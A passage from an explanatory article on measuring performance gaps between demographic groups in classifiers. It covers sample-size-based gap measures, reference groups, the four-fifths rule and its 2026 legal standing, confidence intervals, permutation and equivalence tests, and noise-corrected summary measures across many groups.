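| 10% and 20% | 10 points | 2 | 213 |
| 0% and 10% | 10 points | undefined | 42 |
| 20% and 40% | 20 points | 2 | 88 |
| 5% and 10% | 5 points | 2 | 463 |

The sample size needed to detect a gap is a compromise between the difference and the ratio. As errors become rarer, a fixed difference takes a smaller sample to detect and so counts as a larger gap, while a fixed ratio takes a larger sample and counts as a smaller one. The sample size is the same whether the evaluator counts errors or correct decisions, and it can still be calculated when one group's rate is zero. As both rates approach zero, it grows without limit, so the gap counts as vanishing whatever the ratio. For rates of 0.01% and 0.02%, a ratio of 2, the formula gives about 250,000 people per group.

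Ivrissimtzis and colleagues acknowledge that N depends on the chosen risks and the type of statistical test. Changing the risks multiplies every N by the same constant, which leaves the ranking of algorithms unchanged, but a different test might change the ranking. The researchers therefore use the measure only to rank algorithms, and work out the details only for two groups with samples of equal size.

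The measure also treats the error rates as known, which is a serious weakness when a group is small. If the classifier had missed 5 of Group B's 20 positive cases instead of 6, N would be about 1,190; if it had missed 7, N would be about 150. A single person can change N several-fold because N depends on the square of the gap. A gap that is hard to detect can also still be harmful. Rates of 0.01% and 0.02% could mean thousands of extra wrongful arrests if police searched a large enough population. N is therefore useful for planning a test but is a poor measure of how much harm the errors do.

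### The comparison group

With more than two groups, the evaluator must also choose what to compare each group with, and this choice can change even the direction of a gap. Suppose each group has the same number of truly positive people, and a classifier's TPRs are 0.90 for younger men, 0.78 for older men, 0.78 for older women and 0.62 for younger women.

| Comparison | Gap for younger women | Gap for older women |
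|---|---|---|
| Best-served group (younger men) | −28 points | −12 points |
| Group that differs in both sex and age | −16 points | −12 points |
| Everyone outside the group | −20 points | +1 point |
| Whole population | −15 points | +1 point |

Older women do slightly better than the population as a whole, but much worse than younger men. Both statements are correct.

Comparing every group with every other avoids having to choose a reference group, but the number of comparisons grows quickly, from 6 with 4 groups to 190 with 20. Sutariya and Petersen warn that correcting for so many tests can leave no significant results even when sizeable gaps exist. They also ask whether it makes sense to compare overlapping groups, such as women and young women.

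Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox compares each group with its complement, which requires only one test per group. A group's complement is normally everyone outside it, but they define it as the people who differ on every trait that defines the group. They would compare women under 25 with people who are not women and are 25 or older, leaving out older women and younger men. This gives a sharp contrast, but it cannot show whether sex, age or the combination is responsible for a gap. It can also miss the largest gap. In the example, younger women are compared with older men, but the gap with younger men is larger because the classifier works better for them than for older men.

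A comparison with the whole population always understates a group's distance from everybody else, because the population includes the group itself. If the group supplies a share w of the people in the denominator, then

gap from the whole = (1 − w) × gap from everyone else.

In the running example, Group B supplies 20 of the 420 truly positive people, so its gap from the whole is 9.5 points instead of 10. Group A supplies the other 400, and its gap from the whole is half a point. A classifier could therefore serve a large majority badly and that group's gap from the whole would still be small. Gaps from the whole, or from everyone else, can also change when the mix of people changes, even if the classifier performs the same for each group.

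The best-served group is a natural standard for judging who is losing out, because it shows what the classifier can achieve for some people. However, a small group may have the highest measured rate by luck. Suppose the running example had a Group C with five truly positive people, and the classifier found all five. Measured against C, Group B's gap would be 30 points instead of 10, and Group A's would be 20. But if C's true TPR were 0.80, the same as A's measured rate, the classifier would still find all five in about a third of samples.

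Evaluators can avoid this by choosing a reference group in advance. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, uses both approaches when testing a method for reducing gaps on datasets from lending, criminal justice and other fields. The differences compare the most and least favoured groups, and tiny groups determine some of them. The ratios compare pairs fixed beforehand, such as the lowest and highest income quartiles. With a fixed pair, a ratio can be above or below 1, so the evaluator has to work out which direction is harmful. A ratio above 1 favours the first group if the classifier predicts passing the bar exam, but disadvantages it if the classifier predicts defaulting on a loan. Choosing the pair in advance also stops evaluators from searching the results for a striking contrast and then testing it as if they had expected it, a practice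 that Sutariya and Petersen warn against.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for a ratio is the four-fifths rule. A selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially worse outcome for the group with the lower rate. A panel advising California's fair employment commission drew up the rule in 1971, and US federal agencies adopted it in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978.

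If the running example were a hiring tool, it would select 24% of Group A and 16% of Group B, a ratio of 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule. The rejection rates, 76% and 84%, have a ratio of 0.90, which would pass, so the rule gives a definite result only because it specifies selection rates. A small difference can also fail the rule while a large one passes. Selection rates of 2% and 1.5% fail with a difference of half a percentage point, but rates of 98% and 80% pass even though the second group's applicants are ten times as likely to be rejected.

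The rule was never a complete legal test. An employer can defend a practice that fails it by showing that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Smaller gaps can also count as adverse impact if they are both statistically and practically significant, since a fixed tolerance does not account for chance. Outside employment, the rule is mostly a research convention. Narla notes that US law on lending discrimination does not adopt it.

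The rule's official standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) guidelines on disparate impact, which concern neutral practices that harm one group more than another, are unconstitutional. The opinion covers the 1978 guidelines, according to *U.S. Department of Justice “Declares” EEOC’s Disparate-Impact Framework Unconstitutional*, by the law firm Felhaber Larson. It binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. NT Lakis reports that the federal personnel office has removed references to the guidelines from its own rules, effective July 31.

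The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretive guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists projected dates of November 2026 for the final action and January 2027 for it to take effect. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The commission had apparently not completed the rescission by early December 2026. Disparate-impact claims would survive rescission because they rest on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce.

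### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, enforced since July 2023, requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent "bias audit" and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, by dividing the category's selection rate by that of the most selected category. The calculation resembles the four-fifths rule, but the city sets no minimum ratio. The law does not depend on the federal guidelines, and National Law Review warns employers that the federal changes do not reduce their exposure under state and local law.

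Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category scoring above the median of the whole sample. But an employer may use a far stricter cut-off. In the earlier example with bell-shaped scores, the ratio was 0.85 at the median and 0.66 when only the top 5% were selected, so an employer could publish the higher ratio while interviewing only the top 5%.

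An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the exclusion and still report the category's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate. Exclusion can prevent chance results for a few applicants from setting the rate that other categories are compared with, but it can also change every other ratio. Suppose a tool selects 60% of applicants in a very small category (9 of 15) and 40% and 34% in two large ones. With the small category included, the large ones have ratios of 0.67 and 0.57. Without it, their ratios are 1 and 0.85. Exclusion also removes the ratios for small categories, often intersectional groups, that the tool may treat badly.

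### How a ratio can hide the rates behind it

A ratio can reach 1 because a disadvantaged group's treatment improves or because everyone's treatment gets worse. In Narla's analysis of data from the US lender Lending Club, a model that predicted defaults flagged borrowers in the lowest income quartile 2.778 times as often as those in the highest, although the observed default rates differed by a factor of only 1.44. Narla then applied a standard correction that sets a separate threshold for each group to equalize their selection rates. The ratio fell to 0.973, which looks like near equality.

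But the correction raised the share of borrowers predicted to default from under 4% to about 40% in every income quartile, including the lowest. Only 20% of borrowers in the data defaulted, so at least half of those flagged must have been people who would repay. If a lender refused everyone flagged, low-income borrowers would be far worse off than before.

The difference in selection rates between the most and least flagged quartiles was only 2.4 points before the correction and 1.8 points afterwards. The original ratio was high largely because the model flagged so few people. In a set of agricultural loans, the ratio of predicted defaults between partnerships and corporations moved close to equality, from 0.653 to 1.042, but the largest difference between business types more than tripled, from 0.9 to 3.1 points. Predicted default rates rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%, compared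 with an actual rate of 5%.

Part of the rise in the rates may come from a change of objective rather than from equalising the groups. The original models used the software's default threshold, while the correction also chose thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the specificity. Narla points out this possibility but did not test it separately. Whatever the cause, a reader given only the ratios of 2.778 and 0.973 would conclude that the correction had succeeded. The rates for each quartile show that the model now predicts default for ten times as many people. Publishing every group's rate, with the counts used to calculate it, prevents this mistake and lets readers calculate whichever difference or ratio they need.

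## Judging whether a gap between two groups is more than chance

The 10-point TPR gap in the running example could be due to chance, because Group B's rate comes from only 20 people. To address this, evaluators can report an interval, which is a range of true gaps compatible with the data, or use a test to decide whether the gap is more than chance.

### An interval for the gap

When two groups are independent, the standard error of the gap between them is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The standard error of the TPR is 0.02 for Group A and 0.102 for Group B, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.02² + 0.102²), or about 0.104. Almost all of this comes from Group B, so testing a million more members of Group A would only reduce it to 0.102.

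The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gap, here from about −0.10 to 0.30. Across repeated samples, 95% of the intervals calculated this way should contain the true gap. The data are compatible with a true positive rate that is anywhere from 30 percentage points lower for B than for A to 10 points higher.

A significance test uses the same arithmetic to check the measured gap against a null hypothesis, usually that the true gap is zero. The p-value is the probability of measuring a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the null hypothesis is true. Here it is about 0.34. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05, which for this simple test is equivalent to the 95% interval excluding zero.

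The gap between two groups can be statistically significant even when their separate 95% intervals overlap, so checking for overlap can't replace testing the gap itself. If the two rates have equal standard errors, the gap is significant at the 5% level once it reaches 2.8 times that standard error, but the intervals overlap until it reaches 3.9 times.

Ratios need confidence intervals too, and evaluators usually calculate them on the log scale because the sampling distribution of a ratio is skewed. The selection-rate ratio of 0.67 fails the four-fifths rule, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.92, so the true ratio could be above the 0.8 threshold.

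All these formulas assume that the cases are independent, which is often untrue of medical records because one patient can appear several times. In one comparison, *Same Model, Different People* (2026) calculates the TPRs of two racial groups from 43 and 31 hospital readmissions, which come from only 38 and 24 patients. Treating each readmission as a separate patient would make the intervals too narrow.

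### Why the simple interval fails in small groups

The simple interval's standard error is calculated from the measured rate, as if that were the true rate. In a small sample, the measured rate can be far from the true one, and the problem is worst near 0% and 100%. If the classifier had found all 20 of B's positive cases, the formula would give a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%.

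If the true TPR is 0.95, this happens in 36% of samples, and the supposed 95% interval contains the true rate only about 64% of the time.

The Wilson interval, which Sutariya and Petersen use for rates in their toolbox, avoids this. It includes every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, with the standard error calculated at that possible true rate. For 14 detections out of 20, it runs from 0.48 to 0.85, while the simple interval runs from 0.50 to 0.90. The Wilson interval reasonably excludes 0.90, because a classifier with that true TPR would find 14 or fewer in only about 1% of samples. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 0.84 to 1. When the true TPR is 0.95, the Wilson interval contains it in about 92% of samples of 20, which is below the intended 95% but far better than the simple interval's 64%.

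Two Wilson intervals can be combined into an interval for the gap by replacing each group's 1.96 standard errors with the distance from its measured rate to the relevant end of its Wilson interval. For the running example, this gives −0.06 to 0.32. The conclusion is the same, but the range has shifted towards larger disadvantages for Group B.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* includes an extreme case from the Adult income data. One group had two members in the test set, and the classifier selected neither. The normal formula put the group's selection rate between 19.2 and 20.4 points below everyone else's. That range is too narrow for a sample of two people. Because their outcomes were identical, the formula counted the group's own chance error as zero.

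### How many people a test needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a gap of a given size. Researchers often plan for 80% power at the 5% significance level, allowing for gaps in either direction. The formula that Ivrissimtzis and colleagues use as a measure of gaps was designed to calculate the sample size needed for a chosen power. With those settings, detecting a gap between TPRs of 0.70 and 0.80 requires 292 truly positive people per group. The earlier figure of 319 was for a one-sided test with 90% power.

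| True TPR in A | True TPR in B | Positive cases needed in each group | Members of B to test at a base rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 38 | 380 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 81 | 810 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 292 | 2,920 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 1,092 | 10,920 |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | about 25,600 | about 256,000 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample needed to detect it. For one of the face recognition algorithms that Ivrissimtzis and colleagues compared, the miss rates for Black women and Black men differed by a third of a percentage point. Detecting that difference under their stricter settings would take 88,612 people of each sex.

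In the running example, Group A's 400 positive cases slightly reduce the number Group B needs for 80% power, to about 240. Group B has only 20, so the test could reliably detect only gaps of around 30 points or more.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an audit procedure for medical risk models on synthetic data, with 16 diseases and 15 ways of grouping patients, such as by income or insurance. How often a grouping produced significant results was only moderately related to the size of its gaps (a rank correlation of 0.56). The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest gap detectable with the available data. Whether a gap is found significant therefore depends partly on how much data there is for the groups. When an audit finds nothing, there may be no gap, the auditor may have looked in the wrong place, or the groups may have been too small, and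 the output looks the same in each case.

Low power also distorts the gaps that reach significance. Suppose B's true TPR is 0.70 and A's measured TPR is 0.80. B's measured TPR is significantly lower under the simple test only if the classifier detects 11 or fewer of B's 20 positive cases, which happens in about 11% of samples. The measured gap is then at least 25 points, two and a half times the true gap. An evaluator who reports only significant gaps will therefore exaggerate the gaps in small groups.

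The sample size should be fixed in advance. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) points out that most fairness tests assume a fixed dataset. If there is no real gap, an auditor who tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of data, stopping at the first significant result, will still report one about 14% of the time. Auditors who monitor a classifier in use need tests designed for repeated checks.

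### The bootstrap

Some measures, such as the AUC, have no simple formula for the standard error, but the bootstrap can estimate it by resampling the data. To apply it to the TPR gap, the evaluator draws 400 people at random from A's 400 positive cases and 20 from B's 20, putting each person back after each draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all. They compute the gap in this sample and repeat the process a few thousand times. The standard deviation of the resulting gaps estimates the standard error, and the middle 95% of them form the percentile interval. If people have several records each, the evaluator should draw people instead of records.

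In the running example, the bootstrap gives roughly the same interval as the simple formula, from −0.10 to 0.30. It also has the same weakness, because resampling cannot produce outcomes that are absent from the original sample. If the classifier found all 20 of B's positive cases, every artificial sample would contain 20 detections, and the spread for Group B would be zero. For the two unselected people in the Adult data, the bootstrap interval was again 19.2 to 20.4 points. The bootstrap goes wrong in a different way for measures that summarise many groups.

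### Shuffling the groups

A permutation test simulates the case where group membership makes no difference. The evaluator shuffles the group labels among the people in the test data, recomputes the gap and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the observed one.

DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) show in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* that plain shuffling tests the wrong hypothesis, even though it appears to need no assumptions. It simulates two groups that are alike in every respect, including their base rates, but an evaluator usually wants to know only whether one rate, such as the TPR, is equal. The test can therefore give a significant result when the groups have equal TPRs but differ in other ways.

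Their simulation had two groups of 200 people, with base rates of 80% and 20%. The classifier's TPR was 90% in both, so there was no true gap. A test at the 5% level should have raised a false alarm in 5% of runs, but plain shuffling did so in 12.2%.

The excess arises because shuffled gaps vary less than real gaps do by chance. The first group has about 160 positive cases and the second about 40, which gives the TPR gap a standard error of 0.053. Shuffling gives each group about 100, which lowers the standard error to 0.042. An ordinary chance gap therefore looks unusually large compared with the shuffled gaps. The same would happen in the running example, where shuffling everyone would give Group B about 38 positive cases instead of 20.

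DiCiccio and colleagues fix the test by dividing each gap by its own standard error, both in the real data and in every shuffle. A gap of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.05 becomes 2, as does a gap of 0.08 with a standard error of 0.04. In large samples this ratio follows the same bell curve whatever the base rates are, so the real value can be compared with the shuffled ones. In the simulation, the false alarm rate fell to 4.9%. A simple form of the bootstrap, which they also tried, had a rate of 10.8%.

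The fault also affected FairTest, an open-source auditing tool that used plain shuffling to look for correlations between a personal trait and a model's errors. In a simulation designed to expose the problem, FairTest reported a correlation in 75% of runs although none existed, compared with 4% for the repaired test.

A simpler remedy for a TPR gap is to shuffle group labels among the truly positive people only, which keeps the number of positive cases in each group fixed. In the running example, the classifier missed 86 of the 420 positive people. A random 20 of those 420 would include at least six misses about a fifth of the time, so B's six misses are not unusual.

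A test with the right false alarm rate can still miss real gaps. In simulations reported in *FairTree* (2026), a paper on a method for finding groups that a model serves badly, a permutation test kept to its 5% false alarm rate but had almost no power to detect moderate gaps that another test often detected. The repaired test also needs reasonably large groups, because the standard error it divides by can be zero in a group where the classifier makes no errors.

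### A test that adapts to group size

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* combines a test for large groups with another for small ones. It compares a group with everyone outside it, mainly on selection rates:

1. Count the people selected and not selected, inside the group and outside it.
2. If all four counts are at least 30, use the normal test described above.
3. If any count is below 30, use a Bayesian test instead.
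4. Report the gap with its interval, and flag the group if the 95% interval excludes zero.

A Bayesian test starts with a prior, which is how plausible each possible rate was before anyone saw the data. The default is a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible and in effect adds one imaginary person to each of the four counts. A computer then draws thousands of pairs of rates in proportion to how plausible they are given the data, computes the gap for each pair and takes the middle 95% of those gaps.

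In the running example, the selection-rate counts are 480 and 1,520 in Group A and 32 and 168 in Group B. All are above 30, so the normal test applies. The gap is 8 points, with an interval of about 3 to 13 points, which is significant. The TPR counts are 320 and 80 in Group A and 14 and 6 in Group B. Two of these are below 30, so the Bayesian test applies to the TPR gap. Its interval is about −6 to 32 points, practically the same as the one from the two Wilson intervals, and the test does not flag the group.

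The cut-off of 30 is a rule of thumb, but the researchers checked it against other values. Across 20 random splits of the Adult data, the procedure flagged 1,159 groups with a cut-off of 1, which applies the normal test almost everywhere. With any cut-off from 10 to 1,000, it flagged between 1,096 and 1,098. About 60 of the flags at a cut-off of 1 seem to have come from applying the normal test to groups too small for it.

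The procedure also shows when a group is too small for any result to count as evidence of a disadvantage. If 50% of all people are refused, a group of 10 must have at least nine refusals to count as evidence. If 90% are refused, the group must have at least 35 members, and in a group of exactly 35, all of them must be refused. Refusals are so common at that rate that 35 fairly treated people would all be refused about 2.5% of the time. A hiring tool that rejects 90% of applicants could therefore reject every member of a 30-person group without the test showing a disadvantage.

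The Bayesian test is also weak in tiny groups, where the prior affects the result more than the data do. For the two unselected people in the Adult data, the flat prior gives an interval from 19 points below everyone else to 49 points above. Priors based on the training data put the upper end at no more than 4 points above. The flat prior doesn't guarantee a 5% false alarm rate either. Suppose a tool selects 10% of people, and a group's only member is selected. The interval for that group's selection rate runs from 16% to 99%, so the test indicates an advantage, even though a fairly treated person would be selected 10% of the time. The choice of method hardly matters once a group has a couple of hundred members. For 210 white women over 65, the ends of the normal and Bayesian intervals differ by no more than a point.

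### Fixed tolerances and significance tests

Many audits compare the measured gap with a fixed tolerance, such as 5 or 10 points, without a statistical test. This makes the evaluator state how large a gap matters, but it ignores sample size, so a gap measured on 20 people is treated the same as one measured on 20,000. Even with no true gap, a sample of 20 positive cases from Group B would differ from A's TPR of 0.80 by 10 points or more about 40% of the time. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* describes a small group in the COMPAS data whose gap exceeded a 10-point tolerance in about half of 20 random splits.

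Significance tests account for noise but don't measure whether a gap is large enough to matter. With a million positive cases in each group, TPRs of 80.0% and 79.8% differ significantly, though few people would call the classifier unfair for that. With 20 positive cases in group B, a test would usually miss a true gap of 20 points. The size-adaptive test was proposed as a way to replace arbitrary tolerances with significance. But the 5% level is also a convention, and it sets how much evidence to require without setting how large a gap is acceptable.

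If a classifier passes whenever a test finds no significant gap, developers also have an incentive to test few people, since that is the easiest way to pass. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, object that a non-significant result shows only a lack of evidence against a system, not that it complies with a standard.

### Equivalence testing

Equivalence testing reverses the usual null hypothesis by assuming that the true gap is at least as large as a stated tolerance. The classifier passes only if the data rule this out. The method comes from drug regulation, where manufacturers use it to show that one version of a medicine works like another. Huang and Hooker favour it for audits of insurance prices because it puts the burden of proof on the firm.

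The procedure uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gap above the tolerance and one to rule out a gap below minus the tolerance. At the 5% level, the classifier passes both exactly when the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely within the tolerance. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side. Huang and Hooker call the result a pass if the whole interval is inside the tolerance, a fail if it is all outside, and "insufficient information" otherwise.

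With a tolerance of 5 points, the three approaches give different answers for the running example.

| Rate | Measured gap | 90% interval | Fixed tolerance | Significance test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 0 points | −4 to 4 | Pass | Not significant | Pass |
| TPR | 10 points | −7 to 27 | Fail | Not significant | Insufficient information |
| Selection rate | 8 points | 3 to 13 | Fail | Significant | Insufficient information |

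The significance test gives the same result for the FPR and TPR, although the data show that the FPR gap is small and show very little about the TPR gap. The selection rates almost certainly differ, but the difference could be as small as 3 points, so it may not exceed the tolerance.

Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) apply this reasoning to their own company's product in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*. The product reads requests for medical treatment and recommends either approval or human review. They compared its recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases, using a tolerance of 5 points and the stricter 95% interval. Most of the comparisons, which covered sex, age, race and a rough measure of economic status, fell within the tolerance. The comparison by race was inconclusive because too few records stated the patient's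 race, which a significance test alone could have made look like evidence of no gap.

Passing an equivalence test takes a lot of data. If the true TPR is 0.80 in both groups, the evaluator needs about 1,100 positive cases in each for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is within 5 points. If the true gap is 3 points, which is still acceptable, the number rises to about 5,200. Many small groups will never have enough positive cases to pass, however well the classifier serves them. When there is insufficient information, Huang and Hooker recommend collecting more data or following a procedure agreed beforehand.

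A regulator who wants to penalise a firm may need the opposite burden of proof. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) start by assuming that the gap is within the tolerance, and declare a violation only on strong evidence that it is larger. They apply the test to the PPV of COMPAS, which is higher for Black defendants than for white ones, and conclude with 90% confidence that the gap is at least 2.5 points. They would therefore declare a violation if the tolerance were 1 point, but not if it were 3.

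Their bound is too high because it treats the white defendants' PPV as known, although it is estimated from only 854 people rated higher risk. Allowing for chance error in both groups lowers the bound to about 1.3 points, or 0.6 points with 95% confidence. The 95% bound is too low to establish even the 1-point violation.

When the interval includes the tolerance, a different sample could easily change the verdict, and so could a change in how the model is run. *Same Model, Different People* reran identical models under different numerical settings, such as the precision of the arithmetic, and checked whether each gap stayed on the same side of a 5-point tolerance. Six of the 17 verdicts whose interval included the tolerance changed, and none of the other 43 did.

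Because the tolerance can determine whether the groups count as equivalent, the evaluator has to set it before seeing the results and justify it by the harm an error does. A tolerance of five percentage points may be reasonable when an error sends a request to a human reviewer. But given enough data, a screening test that misses 1% of cancers in one group and 4% in another would also be judged equivalent for the two groups under that tolerance, even though its miss rate is four times as high in the second.

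## Summarising many groups without exaggerating the gap

An interval or a test covers one pair of groups at a time. An evaluator who divides the Adult income data by five races and eight age bands has 40 intersectional groups and 780 possible pairs, and may have to repeat the comparison for hundreds of candidate models. Many evaluators therefore combine all the groups' rates into one number, called a summary measure. Lum and colleagues collected the summary measures used in research papers and auditing software, and found that all of them exaggerate the gaps on average.

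### The measures in use

Suppose there are K groups. Y_k is the measured rate of group k, and Ȳ is the average of the K rates, weighting every group equally whatever its size. The last column of the table uses the four TPRs from the earlier example of age and sex: 0.90, 0.78, 0.78 and 0.62.

| Summary measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Largest minus smallest (the range) | max Y_k − min Y_k | 0.28 |
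| Ratio of largest to smallest | max Y_k / min Y_k | 1.45 |
| Largest deviation | max \|Y_k − Ȳ\| | 0.15 |
| Mean deviation | (1/K) × Σ\|Y_k − Ȳ\| | 0.075 |
| Variance | [1/(K − 1)] × Σ(Y_k − Ȳ)² | 0.0132 |
| Generalized entropy index, with α = 2 | [1/(Kα(α − 1))] × Σ[(Y_k/Ȳ)^α − 1] | 0.008 |

The range, the ratio and the largest deviation depend on the most extreme groups, while the other measures use all the rates. The generalized entropy index comes from research on income inequality, and its parameter α determines how strongly it responds to high rates. With α = 2, it equals half the variance (calculated by dividing by K rather than K − 1) divided by the squared average.

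Fairlearn computes the range and the ratio, but inverts the ratio so that 1 means equality and lower values mean larger gaps. It also reports an "equalized odds difference", which is the larger of the TPR range and the FPR range. IBM's and LinkedIn's auditing tools use the entropy index. Lum and colleagues found nobody using the variance, but added it because it was the only measure whose exaggeration they could express as a simple formula.

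The amount of chance error in Y_k depends on n_k, the number of people in the rate's denominator. For the FPR, this is the number of truly negative people. Lum and colleagues describe the FPR as the share of truly positive people who are classified as negative, which is the false negative rate, but this mistake does not affect their results.

### How chance creates gaps between equal groups

Suppose a classifier's true TPR is 0.80 in every group, so all the true gaps are zero, and each group has 50 truly positive people in the test data. The measured rates still scatter around 0.80 with a standard error of 0.057, and the range is the difference between the rates that are highest and lowest by chance.

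| Number of groups | Expected range | Expected mean deviation | Expected variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.0032 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.0032 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.0032 |

With 100 groups, the expected range is 28 percentage points, even though the classifier works equally well for everybody. That is as large as the range in the age and sex example. With ten groups, the lowest rate is typically about four fifths of the highest. If these were selection rates, a tool that treated all ten groups identically would fail the four-fifths rule about half the time.

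The measured gap between two groups chosen in advance is statistically unbiased, but when the evaluator takes its absolute value, chance errors no longer cancel out, as with the expected calibration error. If a classifier performs equally well on two groups, but the measured difference is +0.06 in half of all samples and −0.06 in the other half, the average difference is zero and the average absolute difference is 0.06. Lum and colleagues use this property of absolute values, a case of Jensen's inequality, to prove that the mean deviation and the largest deviation are too high on average. Squaring the deviations, as the variance does, has the same effect.

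The range exaggerates the gap most when the groups' true rates are alike, so it is most misleading for a nearly fair classifier. By contrast, if two groups of 50 have true rates 30 points apart, chance almost never reverses their order, and the absolute difference is about right on average. A correction that closes most of a real gap may also seem to have achieved little, because chance would produce some measured range even if no true gap remained.

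Lum and colleagues tested all six measures by simulation. They divided 5,000 people evenly among 5 to 150 groups, with true rates evenly spaced between 0.9 and a lower limit they varied, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Every measure was too high on average, and the excess grew with the number of groups. Lum made the same point in a 2022 talk. According to the Computing Community Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023), measured "bias" rises with the number of groups, "but this is just statistical noise".

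The table above separates two causes of that rise, having more groups and having fewer people in each. If group size stays the same, the range still grows with the number of groups because extreme values become more likely by chance, but the expected variance stays at 0.0032. The variance rose in the simulation only because dividing 5,000 people among more groups made each group smaller.

Comparing different ways of grouping the same people is therefore unreliable. Suppose an evaluator divides 5,000 people into 15 equal age groups and then into 40 equal language groups, and the classifier's true accuracy is 0.80 for everyone. The expected range in measured accuracy is about 0.08 by age and 0.15 by language, so the evaluator would wrongly conclude that accuracy varies about twice as much by language as by age. Comparing two similar models on the same groups is safer, because chance inflates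 both ranges by similar amounts.

Lum and colleagues point out that a developer who overestimates a model's gaps between groups may retrain it under fairness constraints, which often reduces its accuracy. If the gaps were mostly noise, every group loses accuracy without any benefit.

### How much chance adds to the variance

The variance is the easiest measure to correct because the expected excess has an exact formula. Let μ_k be group k's true rate and μ̄ the average of the true rates. Each measured rate Y_k equals μ_k plus a chance error with mean zero and standard deviation σ_k, the group's standard error. The errors are independent across groups.

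1. Expanding the squares gives Σ(Y_k − Ȳ)² = ΣY_k² − KȲ².
2. The average of a squared quantity is the square of its average plus its variance, so ΣY_k² is Σμ_k² + Σσ_k² on average.
3. The variance of Ȳ is Σσ_k²/K², so KȲ² is Kμ̄² + Σσ_k²/K on average.
4. Subtracting the result of step 3 from that of step 2 leaves Σ(μ_k − μ̄)² + [(K − 1)/K] × Σσ_k².
5. Dividing by K − 1 gives

expected measured variance = true variance + (1/K) × Σσ_k².

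The excess is the average squared standard error. In the example with equal true rates, each squared standard error is 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032, which accounts for all of the measured variance in the table. Small groups contribute most of the excess. In the running example, the squared standard error of the TPR is 0.0004 for Group A and 0.0105 for Group B, so 96% of the excess comes from B.

The independence assumption does not hold when groups share members. If an evaluator includes both women and young women, a chance increase in the rate for young women also raises the rate for women. Because the two rates move together, chance spreads them apart less than it would if the groups were independent, and subtracting the full average removes too much.

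### Subtracting the noise

Since the expected excess is known, the evaluator can estimate it and subtract it:

corrected variance = measured variance − (1/K) × Σ[Y_k(1 − Y_k)/n_k].

Suppose each of the four groups defined by age and sex has 50 truly positive people. The average squared standard error is 0.0033, so the corrected variance is 0.0132 − 0.0033 = 0.0099. Its square root gives an estimated standard deviation of about 10 points for the true rates, compared with 11.5 points before the correction.

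In the running example, the measured variance of the two TPRs is 0.10²/2 = 0.0050 and the average squared standard error is 0.0055, so the corrected variance is −0.0005. A true variance cannot be negative, so the convention is to report zero. The TPRs of A and B differ no more than expected from chance alone, which agrees with the p-value of 0.34 for the same gap.

The correction is much older than research on classifiers. Lum and colleagues trace it to the statistician William Cochran in 1954, and credit Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin with popularising it for meta-analysis in 1985. Meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, so each study takes the place of a group, and the aim is to estimate how much of the disagreement between studies is real.

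Lum and colleagues tested the correction on 100 simulated groups with 5,000 people in all. In some simulations every group had 50 people, and in others the groups ranged from 10 to 90. The true rates were either all 0.8 or evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.9, which gives a variance of 0.055. The uncorrected variance was too high in every case, while the corrected estimates centred on the true variance.

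### Why the bootstrap adds the noise again

A corrected estimate still needs an interval. If the interval comes from the bootstrap, the obvious method, each resampled variance contains the noise twice, because the measured rates already vary around the true rates and the resampled rates vary again around the measured ones.

With 100 groups of 50 and a true rate of 0.8 in every group, the true variance between groups is zero. The measured variance is 0.0032 on average, and the resampled variance is about 0.0063. Subtracting the noise once leaves about 0.003. A 95% interval would run from roughly 0.002 to 0.005, which excludes the true value of zero.

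For group k, a resampled rate Y*_k has a total variance of

2μ_k(1 − μ_k)/n_k − μ_k(1 − μ_k)/n_k².

The first term is the squared standard error counted twice. The small second term arises because a measured rate is on average slightly nearer to 0 or 1 than the true rate is, which makes the second round of scatter slightly smaller than the first. Lum and colleagues estimate this quantity from each resample and subtract its average, which gives the double-corrected variance:

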